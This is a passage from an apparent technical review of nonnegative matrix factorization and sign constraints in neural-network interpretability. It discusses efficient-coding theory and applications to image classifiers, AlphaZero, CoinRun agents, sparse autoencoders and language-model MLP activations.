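z₁ = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 + √2 and z₂ = (e₁ − e₂)/√2 + √2

The variance of each neuron is still ⅓, but the constant has to be large enough to keep the activity nonnegative when both terms are at their lowest. This raises the total energy to 2(2 + ⅓) = 14/3. If the activities could be negative, neither code would need a constant, and the total would be ⅔ for both. Minimizing energy therefore favors separate neurons only when the sign constraint is added.

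In trained networks, a penalty on the weights replaces the fixed variance. Without this penalty, a network could shrink its activity and compensate with larger output weights. Whittington and colleagues trained small linear networks on mixtures of six independent variables. Networks with all three constraints (nonnegativity, the activity cost and the weight cost) separated the variables, and removing any one constraint produced neurons that mixed variables. Sparsity penalties did not produce the separation, so the sparse activity caused by ReLU can't explain it.

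They also trained a network to represent space and objects that moved between contexts. With ReLU, it developed grid cells and a second group of neurons that responded to positions relative to the objects. Without ReLU, it had a single group of cells with irregular patterns.

Whittington and colleagues described an important limit of the proof in a later correction. A second theorem covered networks that receive only mixtures of the variables, but its published version did not require the code to be linear. Their counterexample uses sign splitting. Let u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2, and use four neurons with the activities max(0, u), max(0, −u), max(0, v) and max(0, −v). These neurons need no constants, and their squared activities add up to u² + v² = e₁² + e₂². Every neuron mixes both variables, but with output weights of the same total size, this code has a penalty of ⅔, compared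 with 4/3 for the best linear code.

Splitting e₁ and e₂ would incur exactly the same penalty as splitting u and v, so in this example nonnegativity no longer favors the original variables. ReLU networks can compute split codes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will separate variables. The evidence that they often do is experimental. For instance, in deep ReLU networks trained on nonlinear data, Whittington and colleagues found mixed neurons in the early layers and separated variables in the later ones.

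### Independence of ranges

Variables in real data are rarely independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that separate neurons can be the best code even when the variables are dependent. The mixed code above needed large constants because e₁ and e₂ sometimes reach −1 together. Suppose instead that they are spread evenly over the diamond |e₁| + |e₂| ≤ 1. They are still uncorrelated and each still ranges from −1 to 1, but they are never extreme at the same time. Separate neurons still need a constant of 1 each, and their mean squared firing rates sum to 7/3. Mixed neurons now need only 1/√2 each, which lowers the sum to 4/3, so mixing is better.

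Dorrell and colleagues turned this into an exact condition for linear codes. Shift each variable to have mean zero, and choose its sign so that its lowest value −m is no farther from zero than its highest. For two variables with covariance c, form the matrix

F = [m₁², −c; −c, m₂²]

where the semicolon separates the rows, and draw the ellipse yᵀF⁻¹y = 1. The cheapest code separates the variables exactly when the convex hull of the data (the smallest convex region that contains them) encloses this ellipse. For uncorrelated variables between −1 and 1, the ellipse is the unit circle. The full square encloses it, but the diamond does not. Trimming the corners of the square is harmless until the cut reaches the circle. Correlation stretches the ellipse toward two opposite corners but never past the sides of the square. So if all four corners occur in the data, the best code separates the variables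 however strongly they are correlated.

Removing one critical data point switched the optimal code from separate to mixed. Across many generated datasets, the condition predicted which codes would separate, while a standard measure of statistical dependence did not. The theory assumes perfect reconstruction, so a single rare point can change the optimal code. If the network is allowed to make small errors, it ignores very improbable points.

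Nonlinear networks followed the same trend. One ReLU network was trained on images with a single lit pixel to output which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. When all combinations were equally common, the network used separate neurons for the two outputs, but only under the nonnegativity and energy constraints. Removing combinations at the corners of the range made the neurons increasingly mix the two variables. Correlations that kept the corners had less effect, even when the statistical dependence was just as strong. An image autoencoder that restricts each latent to a set of discrete values showed the same trend, so nonnegativity is probably not the only constraint that can align a code with variables whose ranges are independent.

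The range of the signals also explains when a recurrent network separates two frequencies. A network that must produce cos(ω₁t) and cos(ω₂t) keeps them in separate neurons if ω₂/ω₁ is irrational, but mixes them if one frequency is a multiple of the other. When ω₂ = 2ω₁, the faster wave reaches −1 only when the slower one is at 0, so the pair never reaches (1, −1) or (−1, −1), two corners of the square that bounds its values.

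Dorrell and colleagues used the same idea to reconcile two experiments on grid cells and rewards. In one, the rewards stayed in fixed places during a day, and the grid patterns warped toward them. In the other, periods with a fixed reward alternated with periods of searching for randomly placed ones, and the cells kept a purely spatial code. Position and reward were statistically dependent in both experiments, but only the second allowed every combination of them. Networks trained on a mixture of fixed and random reward locations kept position and reward separate, and this separation broke down only when every room had fixed rewards.

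The theory also implies that single neurons can be misread. In another simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron represented only one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would find that the third object's neurons were correlated with both and conclude that those neurons represented a mixture of the two. Someone who labels the features of an artificial network can make the same mistake if the list of candidate concepts leaves one out.

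### Overlapping directions and paired neurons

In the two-variable example, the network receives the variables directly. In an activation matrix, each variable has a direction, and the directions may overlap. *Convex Efficient Coding* extends the ellipse condition to this case. If two directions overlap, the penalty on weights favors similar encodings of the two variables. This changes the shape of the ellipse, so overlap can either cause or prevent mixing.

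The extended condition is necessary and sufficient for recovering the variables in a form of semi-NMF that adds a constant and penalizes activity and weights. Plain semi-NMF has no criterion for choosing its directions, and the penalties supply one by favoring small activity and weights. If the data fail the condition, the code with the lowest penalty reconstructs the data perfectly but mixes the variables that generated them.

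The proof works with the dot products between the codes of every pair of inputs. With more neurons than inputs, the problem is convex in these dot products, so any local optimum is global. Rotating all the codes leaves the dot products unchanged, so they don't usually determine what single neurons do. But if the neurons' activities are spread widely enough, every rotation other than a reordering of the neurons makes some activity negative. Requiring nonnegative activities then makes the optimal responses of single neurons unique as well. The proof doesn't give a practical algorithm, because checking whether a matrix of dot products can come from nonnegative codes is NP-hard.

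*Convex Efficient Coding* also derives when a nonlinear code should use sign splitting. The retina has ON cells, which respond to increases in light, and OFF cells, which respond to decreases. For a nonnegative variable I, the cheapest code uses only ON neurons if

P(I = 0) > ⟨I⟩² / ⟨I²⟩

where ⟨ ⟩ denotes an average. Suppose I is zero with probability p and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1. The right side is then ¾(1 − p), so the OFF neurons disappear once p exceeds 3/7. A variable that is usually absent gets one kind of neuron, while one that is usually present gets an opposing pair. The result concerns networks that minimize energy, but Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, finds that a variant of range independence also helps determine which features an SAE dictionary can keep.

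### Networks trained with nonnegative features

Machine learning researchers have added sign constraints to networks specifically to make them easier to interpret. Contrastive learning is a natural place to try this. It uses unlabeled images and makes two altered copies of each one. The network is trained to produce similar feature vectors for copies of the same image and dissimilar vectors for different images. The loss depends only on dot products between the vectors, so rotating them all together leaves it unchanged, and individual features need not mean anything.

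Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put a ReLU on the output in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*. For one version of the loss, training is equivalent to minimizing

‖Ā − FFᵀ‖²

where Ā records how often two altered images come from the same original, after normalization, and F contains the feature vectors, scaled by how common each image is. With ReLU, this becomes an NMF in which the same matrix supplies the codes and the directions. They proved that the solution is unique if the images belong to hidden classes and every class has at least one image that belongs to it alone. These images play the same role as the pure inputs in separable NMF.

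About 90 percent of the features were zero for any given image. The table compares the method with ordinary contrastive learning on ImageNet-100, a set of images from 100 classes. The first three rows show how much information a feature carries about the image that the other features don't (multiplied by 100), and the remaining rows show classification accuracy in percent.

| Measure | Signed features | Nonnegative features |
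|---|---|---|
| Separate information, top feature | 0.88 | 7.43 |
| Separate information, top 100 features | 0.69 | 3.87 |
| Separate information, all features | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Linear classifier, all 2,048 features | 66.8 | 68.9 |
| Linear classifier, 512 random features | 66.2 | 64.3 |
| Linear classifier, 512 most active features | 66.5 | 68.9 |
| Whole network after fine-tuning | 77.3 | 79.2 |

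The constraint slightly improved accuracy. Its benefit was concentrated in some features, since the average over all of them hardly changed. Keeping only a random quarter of the features reduced accuracy more for nonnegative features than for signed ones, as one would expect if the information is less evenly spread among the nonnegative features. Keeping the most active quarter didn't reduce accuracy. The constraint can also waste capacity. In one network, 86 of 512 features were zero for every image. A modified gradient reduced this problem on two smaller datasets but worked less well than plain ReLU on ImageNet-100.

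Another measure, class consistency, may exaggerate the difference in interpretability. It is the share of the images activating a feature that belong to the feature's most common class. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (Cui, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports 1.00 percent for signed features on ImageNet-100 and 14.93 percent for nonnegative ones. But a signed feature is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every image counts as activating it. With 100 equally common classes, the score then has to be about 1 percent, even if the feature's largest values all came from one class. The information measure in the table doesn't depend on exact zeros in this way, so it is better evidence.

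Even 14.93 percent is far from one class per feature. Cui and colleagues attribute this partly to shared backgrounds, such as a blue sky that may appear behind both a bird and a plane. Training strengthens the sky feature to match two copies of the bird image, but weakens it to distinguish the bird from the plane. Their method learns gates that can switch features off for each image, with a penalty that favors few open gates. It raised class consistency to 36.14 percent and the accuracy of a linear classifier from 69.63 to 70.44 percent. The method without gates is also nonnegative, so the improvement comes from the gates. The improvement also depends on how the gates are trained, since another version of the method reached a consistency of only 11.66 percent, below the network without gates.

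In *Semi-Nonnegative GPT*, Li, Liu and colleagues extended the approach to models that predict the next element of a sequence, imposing nonnegativity during pretraining. They report sparse, nearly orthogonal representations that still work well on other tasks. But sparse, orthogonal features can be hard to describe, so these properties alone don't establish that each feature stands for a single concept.

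## Image classifiers and a chess network: NMF on ReLU activations

Wang and colleagues had to add a sign constraint during training to get nonnegative features. Many ordinary image classifiers already have nonnegative activations because their layers end in ReLU. Researchers can therefore run NMF on a trained network without changing the network or the data, and can run PCA on the same activations for comparison.

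### From a block of activations to heat maps

A convolutional network applies the same detectors, called channels, at every position of an image. One layer therefore produces a block of h × w × c activations, for a grid of h × w positions and c channels. Deep layers have coarse grids and often 256 or 512 channels. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, factor such blocks in four steps:

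1. Cut the block into its h·w positions. Each position becomes a row with c entries, one per channel.
2. Stack the rows of all n images. A now has n·h·w rows and c columns, and no entry is negative if the layer ends in ReLU.
3. Run NMF with k directions. Each direction is a pattern over channels, and Z holds k codes for every position of every image.
4. Take one column of Z, cut it into n pieces, and arrange each piece as an h × w grid. The grid is a heat map of where the direction occurs in that image, and interpolation enlarges it to the size of the image.

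NMF doesn't use the order of the rows, so it has no information about which positions are neighbors. If a heat map covers one connected region, such as an animal's head, that is because of the activations, not because NMF is biased toward connected regions.

Suppose an image has a 2 × 2 grid and three channels, and contains the parts p₁ = (1,1,0) and p₂ = (0,1,1). PCA subtracts the mean (½,1,½) and returns directions along (1,2,1) and (1,0,−1). The codes are:

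| Position | Activation | NMF codes | PCA codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (1,1,0) | 1, 0 | 0, ½ |
| Top right | (1,2,1) | 1, 1 | ½, 0 |
| Bottom left | (0,0,0) | 0, 0 | −½, 0 |
| Bottom right | (0,1,1) | 0, 1 | 0, −½ |

The first NMF map marks the top row, where p₁ is present, and the second marks the right column, where p₂ is present. The first PCA map is positive where both parts are present and negative where neither is. The second PCA map is positive where only p₁ is present, negative where only p₂ is present, and zero in the top right corner, which contains both.

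Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, flattened the activations of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, in the same way. They factored each image's activations separately, to reduce hundreds of channels to a few groups that a person can take in at a glance. The groups have to be recomputed for each image, so a group's label doesn't carry over to the next image. NMF groups seemed to them more independent and more meaningful than groups found without the nonnegativity constraint, although they represented the activations less efficiently. They gave no measurements to support this.

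### Matching heat maps to labeled parts

Collins and colleagues measured how well the heat maps matched regions that people had outlined. Their score is the area shared by a map and an outlined region, divided by the total area the two cover together. On photographs of a gymnast, a single direction from the classifier VGG-19 covered most of her body. Two directions separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth marked the beam. The method also split the Taj Mahal into dome, towers and building, although the classifier had no class for the Taj Mahal.

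On photographs of cows, the map for the head scored 40.5 percent, compared with 41.6 percent for a model trained on labeled parts. The gap was wider on horses, at 28.9 percent against 47.2 percent. ResNet-101 scored distinctly lower than the VGG models.

The best number of directions was usually between three and five, partly because of the labels. For motorbikes, two directions with mediocre scores both seemed to represent the wheel, but the heat maps showed that one marked the top and the other the bottom, which the labels don't distinguish. A meaningful direction can therefore score low because it is more specific than the labels.

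Collins and colleagues argue that PCA is harder to interpret because its positive and negative entries cancel, but they did not run PCA for comparison. Their results with a single direction can't depend on the sign constraint, because NMF and SVD without centering have the same solution when k = 1. In that setting, their method located the main object correctly in 42.9 percent of photographs, slightly more than the 42.0 percent for the best earlier method they list.

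### A comparison with human subjects

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, compared NMF, PCA and k-means on the same activations and tested the results on people. They factored the last convolutional layer separately for each class, using only images of that class. In ResNet50, the network then averages each channel over all positions and applies a linear layer, so the score of a class splits exactly into contributions:

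score = Σᵢ z̄ᵢ (dᵢ·w) + r̄·w + b

Here z̄ᵢ is the average code of direction i over the image, w contains the class weights, r̄ is the average of what the factorization missed, and b is a constant. (PCA's mean adds another constant.) The weight of a direction, dᵢ·w, is the same for every image. It can be negative even if all the entries of dᵢ are nonnegative, because w has entries of both signs. Directions can therefore cancel in the score even though NMF stops them from canceling in the activations.

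Zhang and colleagues recruited 157 participants online and randomly assigned them to nine groups, one for each combination of three methods and three settings. Two settings used ImageNet photographs, one with ResNet50 and one with another classifier, Inception-V3. The third used ResNet50 on photographs of 200 bird species.

In each trial, a participant saw an image with one region highlighted and had to pick the matching concept from five candidates, so a guess had a 20 percent chance of being right. Each candidate was a row of example images with their own highlighted regions. The candidates were the five highest-weighted of ten directions from the same class. The highlighted image was among the top 10 percent for its direction, which made it likely that the concept was present. There were 5 practice images and 15 test images.

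The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with the standard deviation across participants. The last column is the difference between NMF and PCA divided by the pooled standard deviation, assuming equal group sizes.

| Setting | NMF | K-means | PCA | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4 ± 9.2 | 66.3 ± 13.8 | 37.8 ± 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6 ± 18.6 | 44.8 ± 13.2 | 40.0 ± 8.6 | 1.6 |
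| ResNet50, birds | 81.1 ± 8.4 | 78.6 ± 15.5 | 57.0 ± 11.6 | 2.4 |

NMF beat PCA in all three settings (p < 0.001), with very large effects. NMF differed significantly from k-means only with Inception-V3 (p = 0.019). Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF is more interpretable than PCA and at least as interpretable as k-means. They also write that k-means beat PCA, which holds for both ResNet50 settings but not for Inception-V3 (p = 0.754).

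The study excluded participants who scored below 20 percent. This probably removed more people from the PCA groups, so the true gap may be even larger. However, the p-values reflect variation among participants, and each group judged only 15 test images, so a different choice of classes and concepts could change the gap more than the p-values suggest.

Participants also described each concept in one or two words, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were. The descriptions were more similar for NMF than for PCA in every setting, but the methods differed significantly only on birds, where the similarity was 0.70 for NMF and k-means and 0.59 for PCA. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, people who saw PCA concepts were as confident as those who saw NMF concepts (78 percent) but were right half as often.

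The methods ranked differently on fidelity. Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations with their reconstructions and counted how often the network still predicted the same class. PCA did best for 5 to 50 directions. NMF, the method people interpreted best, was close but fell behind as the number of directions grew, and k-means did worst. With 30 or more directions, using the reconstructions lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percent for both PCA and NMF.

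### Why people misread PCA

Zhang and colleagues explain their result with a drawing in which "mouth" and "eyes" are two perpendicular axes. They assume that only positive amounts of a concept make sense after ReLU. NMF directions start at the origin and can run along the concept axes. PCA moves the origin to the mean of the data, so one end of a direction may point toward negative amounts. The k-means centers lie in sensible directions from the origin, but several may lie in nearly the same direction at different distances, so k-means needs more centers to fit the data equally well.

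We can check this explanation by applying the study's display method to the 2 × 2 example. Zhang and colleagues rescaled each heat map to run from 0 to 1 and highlighted the positions above 0.5. For NMF, this highlights every position that contains p₁ and every position that contains p₂. For PCA, it highlights the top right corner for the first direction and the top left corner for the second. The region with p₂ alone is at the negative end of the second direction, so it is not highlighted. If the PCA routine had returned that direction with the opposite sign, the region with p₁ alone would be missing instead.

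The choice of candidates may have made this worse. Reversing a PCA direction also reverses the sign of its weight dᵢ·w. If the researchers ranked directions by signed weight, the arbitrary signs affected which five directions participants saw.

The example supports the explanation but also suggests other remedies besides nonnegativity. One could display both ends of each PCA direction, leave out the centering, or rotate the directions. In the muscle simulations, signed methods did about as well as NMF once their directions didn't have to be perpendicular. The user study is strong evidence that people read NMF more easily than PCA in its usual display, but much weaker evidence that the sign constraint is the reason, because it tested none of these alternatives.

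K-means partly tests whether signs are what matter, because its codes and directions are also nonnegative on these data. If they were, K-means should have been easier to interpret than PCA in every case, but it wasn't with Inception-V3. Zhang and colleagues mention that a few isolated inputs can produce a meaningless cluster, which might explain the exception.

In *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, Mutahar and Miller (2022) kept the NMF concepts but replaced the linear formula with a decision tree, which they found made the explanations more interpretable.

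### Fit, stability and impossible activations

Fel and colleagues also measured other properties of PCA, k-means and NMF in the comparison that produced the ResNet50 errors reported in the first section. They used the last layer of three classifiers and 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. Each table cell lists results for EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, in that order.

| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
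|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error (lower is better) | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
| Share of codes equal to zero | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Change between subsets of the data (lower is better) | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
| Distance between real and reconstructed distributions (lower is better) | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
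| Out-of-distribution score (lower is better) | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

PCA has the lowest error, as expected from the Eckart–Young theorem, but its directions changed far more from one subset of the data to another. This instability may have causes other than negative values. When two PCA directions explain nearly the same variance, small changes in the data can rotate them by a large angle within their plane. The comparison also matched directions by cosine similarity, which treats a direction and its negative as opposites unless their signs are aligned first.

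The out-of-distribution score measures how far a reconstruction lies from the nearest real activation. PCA can score badly because it may return negative values, which no ReLU layer produces. For the activations (2,0), (0,2) and (0,0), PCA with one direction reconstructs the first as (5/3, −1/3). Its total squared error over all three is 4/3, while the lowest possible error for NMF with one direction is 4. PCA fits better partly because it stores the mean separately and partly because it can use negative values.

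In the real networks, NMF's advantage on this score was clear for EfficientNetV2 and ResNet50 but only 0.01 for MobileNetV2. When measured by the distance between distributions, NMF did better on EfficientNetV2, PCA did better on ResNet50, and they tied on MobileNetV2. The evidence that NMF stays closer to what the network can produce is therefore weaker than the evidence that its directions are more stable.

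Fel and colleagues also trained a small autoencoder with nonnegative codes and directions of either sign. They used it only to show example images for one class, although measuring it would have helped separate the effects of the two sign constraints.

### CRAFT

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, turned NMF into a fuller procedure for explaining a classifier. They crop images that the network assigns to a class, average each crop's activations over its positions so that a concept doesn't depend on its location, and factor the result. For a new image, they keep D fixed and search for the nonnegative codes with the smallest error.

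To find out which concepts matter, they multiply the codes by random numbers between 0 and 1 and run the rest of the network on the altered reconstruction. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index,

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | the multipliers of all other concepts)] / Var(Y)

where Y is the output. It is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, after fixing every multiplier except the one for concept i. If a concept is hard to understand, they take the 10 percent of crops with the largest codes for it and factor an earlier layer on those crops alone. This often splits the concept into clearer ones. Given a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its subconcepts, about three quarters of participants thought the subconcept fit it better.

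In another test, participants studied explanations and then predicted the network's decisions on new images. The score is their accuracy relative to that of people who had seen no explanations. For a classifier of huskies and wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53, against 1.34 for the best conventional heat map and 1.15 for ACE, an earlier method based on k-means. For fossil leaves, CRAFT's lead was small, and for two species of fox it scored 0.87, so the explanations didn't help. Fel and colleagues did not include PCA in these tests, and ACE differs from CRAFT in much more than the factorization, so the scores are weak evidence about the effect of the sign constraint.

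### Chess moves in AlphaZero

Image classifiers learn from labels that people chose, which might be why their directions match human concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero instead learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) ran NMF on its network's activations, which form an 8 × 8 × 256 array with one grid cell for each square of the board. They used 10,000 chess positions, which gives an activation matrix with 640,000 rows for each layer. They computed 36 directions for each of 20 blocks of layers, 720 in total, and plotted each direction's codes on the board.

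Some directions were easy to interpret. One direction in the first layer marked squares that the player could reach by moving diagonally toward the upper right, but only up to three squares away. This fits the network's design. Each convolution combines only neighboring squares, so tracing a long move takes several layers. A direction in the third layer counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Another seemed to mark good moves, including the capture of an undefended queen.

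Most directions in the later layers remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of directions, that activations in later layers may no longer correspond to the square where they are located, or that the directions may represent something too complex to understand without tracing it from earlier layers. The sign constraint is another possible cause. A count of attackers suits NMF because it can't be negative, but a lead in material can favor either player, so NMF would have to represent it with separate directions for the two sides.

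The researchers had more success with linear probes, which predict a known concept from a weighted sum of channels and can subtract one channel from another. The probes could predict many human chess concepts, so the unreadable NMF directions don't show that the network lacks such concepts.

The interpretations fit most of the randomly selected positions that McGrath and colleagues displayed. They caution that an interpretation is definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. The chess results show that NMF can find interpretable directions in a network trained without human games. They don't show whether PCA or ICA would have found the same directions, because McGrath and colleagues ran no factorization without sign constraints.

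### Attributions with two signs

ReLU activations can't be negative, but their effects on the output can. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) factored these effects in *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of a network that plays the video game CoinRun. The player has to dodge saws and enemies to reach a coin, and one output of the network, the value function, estimates the chance of success. For a layer with activations a, they computed the attributions

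a ∘ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

where F is the value function in terms of that layer and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0). A coin usually has a positive attribution and an enemy a negative one.

They made the data nonnegative by sign splitting, but added the negative parts as extra rows instead of extra columns. For example, the attribution (2,−1) becomes the rows (2,0) and (0,1). Both rows use the same directions D, so if their codes are z⁺ and z⁻, the original attribution is approximately (z⁺ − z⁻)D. The combined codes z⁺ − z⁻ can have either sign while the directions are nonnegative, which is the reverse of semi-NMF.

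This choice avoids splitting a feature that raises the estimate in one place and lowers it in another. But no single direction can express that one channel raises the estimate while another lowers it. With extra columns, as in the earlier muscle command example, the attribution would be (2,0,0,1), and one direction could contain both effects.

The choice probably mattered little, because each direction was nearly one-hot, consisting almost entirely of a single channel. NMF mostly picked out important channels that were already readable. Factoring attributions usually picked out more relevant channels than factoring activations, because attributions also reflect whether a channel affects the output.

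The study also tested its features causally. To blind the network to a feature with direction v, Hilton and colleagues edited the next layer's weights so that they ignored the part of the activations along v. After they removed the saw feature, deaths from saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent of levels, while other failures hardly changed. After they removed the feature for enemies moving left, deaths from such enemies rose from 0.16 to 4.69 percent. (Deaths from enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12 to 0.97 percent, but enemies can turn around.)

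These edits are better evidence of faithfulness than reconstruction error, because they changed the behavior that the labels predicted. However, the edited network must have had other ways to detect saws besides the saw feature, because the original network died from saws in 32.20 percent of levels when the researchers made them invisible.

The features' effects could also cancel, which nonnegative directions do nothing to prevent. In one frame, the saw feature had a positive attribution in one position and a negative one right next to it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlated features are the cause. If reaching the end of a level should raise the estimate by 2 percent, the network can add 1 percent each for the coin and the long wall found there, or it can add 3 percent for the coin and subtract 1 percent for the wall.

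NMF can't make a network's features readable if training has not produced readable features. Two researchers judged the features that the same factorization found in networks trained on different numbers of levels. On average, they found 13 percent of the features interpretable after training on 300 levels and 84 percent after training on 100,000. The ratings were subjective and not fully blind, but the difference is large.

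### When SAEs replace NMF

The NMF studies used small dictionaries, with ten directions per class in the user study and 36 per block in AlphaZero. If a layer represents more concepts than that, some must share a direction or be left out. Factoring one class at a time also brings back the swimmer's torso problem, since NMF can spread features shared by all images of the class over several directions. Fel and colleagues note in their 2023 comparison that PCA may instead overlook a shared feature, such as a dog's head that is in every image of a dog, because a constant feature adds no variance.

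SAEs allow much larger dictionaries than NMF and also work on the signed activations of newer vision models, where NMF needs a workaround. For its NMF baseline, *SCoCCA* (2026) shifts the image embeddings before factoring and undoes the shift in the reconstruction, but this doesn't remove the ambiguity that adding a constant can introduce.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, used semi-NMF and convex-NMF instead, and compared them with several kinds of SAE on four vision models. At equal sparsity, the SAEs had lower reconstruction error but were less stable. Two SAEs that differ only in their random initialization can learn different dictionaries. For one type of SAE on the vision model DINOv2, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5 after matching the directions one to one. Fel and colleagues take this to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts recur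 and the other half are new, but the average would be the same if every direction had turned by 60°.

Their remedy, the archetypal SAE, makes every direction a weighted average of real activations, as in convex-NMF. This restricts where the directions can lie, not their signs. The constraint made the dictionaries about as stable as those of the classical methods, and a slightly relaxed version reconstructed the activations as well as standard SAEs.

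All the methods in this comparison have nonnegative codes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) accordingly describes SAE reconstructions as points in a cone, and the same is true of NMF reconstructions. The constraint on the codes therefore can't explain why SAEs fit better and are less stable.

Nobody knows the true features of these networks, so we can't directly test which dictionary is closer to them. Fel, Lubana and colleagues built a partial substitute for such a test from artificial image mixtures with known ingredients. Another option is to use concept annotations, as in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). This can penalize a latent for a distinction the annotators didn't draw. The motorbike labels similarly had no separate entry for the top of a wheel.

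## Language model MLPs: nonnegative codes with signed directions

Researchers could run NMF directly on activations from image classifiers and AlphaZero because ReLU had already removed the negative values. In most language models, some MLP activations are negative. These are small with GELU but can be large in a gated MLP, and they can have a meaning of their own. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron in layer 30 whose strongest positive activations come from the English pronoun "it" and whose strongest negative activations come from Russian nouns and pronouns, such as the words for "who" and "person".

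### Clipping, shifting and stacking

The simplest workaround is to set negative activations to zero. The *NMF* module in Ecco, a library for inspecting language models, does this because GPT-2 uses GELU, which can output negative values. The module then factors the activations of all layers together, into ten directions by default. For the small model DistilGPT-2, this covers more than 18,000 neurons. The module always uses the same random start, so repeated runs agree even if another start would give different directions.

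With GELU, clipping changes each activation only slightly, but it may change thousands of them at once. If 3,000 neurons are at −0.1, together they have the same L2 norm as a single neuron at 5.5. The loss is more serious in a gated MLP, where clipping would give the neuron in layer 30 the same value for a Russian pronoun as for a word that doesn't affect it.

Shifting keeps this information, but the constant must be at least as large as the magnitude of the most negative value. If a neuron usually stays between −1 and 2 but reaches −20 on one token, its constant must be at least 20, and NMF then mostly fits the constant. Even adding 1 to each neuron in the three-neuron example gave several exact factorizations with different meanings.

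The third workaround, sign splitting, stacks a table P of positive parts next to a table N of negative parts, so that A = P − N. NMF then returns directions with two halves, D⁺ and D⁻, and subtracting the halves gives

A ≈ Z(D⁺ − D⁻)

The stacked factorization has nonnegative codes and directions of either sign, like semi-NMF, but its error is ‖P − ZD⁺‖² + ‖N − ZD⁻‖². Suppose one feature raises a neuron by 1, another lowers it by 1, and an input contains both, leaving the neuron at 0. Semi-NMF reproduces the 0 exactly. The stacked version predicts 1 in both columns, where the data have 0, for a squared error of 2. Stacking therefore prevents features from cancelling, as NMF does, which distorts the decomposition if the network's features do cancel.

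### The two steps of semi-NMF

Semi-NMF accepts signed data as they are. Ding and colleagues compute it by alternating between two updates:

D ← (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀA

Z ← Z ∘ √( ([ADᵀ]⁺ + Z[DDᵀ]⁻) / ([ADᵀ]⁻ + Z[DDᵀ]⁺) )

Here [M]⁺ keeps the positive entries of a matrix and [M]⁻ keeps the absolute values of its negative entries, so M = [M]⁺ − [M]⁻. The first update is ordinary least squares, which gives the best directions in one step because the directions can have either sign. The second extends Lee and Seung's rule for codes to signed data. A positive code stops changing when the fraction equals 1, which happens when the gradient is zero (ADᵀ = ZDDᵀ). If the data and directions contain no negative entries, the factor is the square root of Lee and Seung's, so the codes move the same way in smaller steps. Ding and colleagues proved that neither update can raise the error.

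They start from the 0/1 codes of k-means and add 0.2 to every code, because the codes are updated by multiplication, which can't change a zero. Without the 0.2, the first update to the directions would return the cluster centers, since (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀA would then average the inputs in each cluster. In their example with seven inputs, the larger of each input's two final codes still identified its k-means cluster, but the fourth input had codes of 0.77 and 1.03, so it used both directions almost equally.

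Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, list several flaws of the multiplicative update. Besides being unable to change a zero, it sometimes divides by zero, and a falling error doesn't guarantee that it ends at a stationary point. They instead update the codes of one direction at a time. For a single input a, the best value of code i with the others fixed is

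zᵢ = max(0, (a − Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼdⱼ)·dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖²)

This costs almost the same per round and converges much faster.

### How little the constraint on codes rules out

Gillis and Kumar also proved that any factorization with k directions and signed codes can be converted into one with k + 1 directions, nonnegative codes and the same reconstruction. The extra direction is −(d₁ + … + dₖ). Because the k + 1 directions sum to zero, adding the same constant to all of an input's codes doesn't change its reconstruction, and a large enough constant makes every code nonnegative.

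For p₁ = (1,1,0) and p₂ = (0,1,1), the SVD directions are (1,2,1) and (1,0,−1), and p₂ has the codes ½ and −½. The extra direction is (−2,−2,0). Adding ½ to each code gives

p₂ = 1·(1,2,1) + 0·(1,0,−1) + ½·(−2,−2,0)

The codes are nonnegative, but the dictionary still contains the contrast (1,0,−1), and the new direction is used only to subtract. Requiring nonnegative codes therefore adds at most one direction to the dictionary and doesn't by itself produce a parts-based decomposition.

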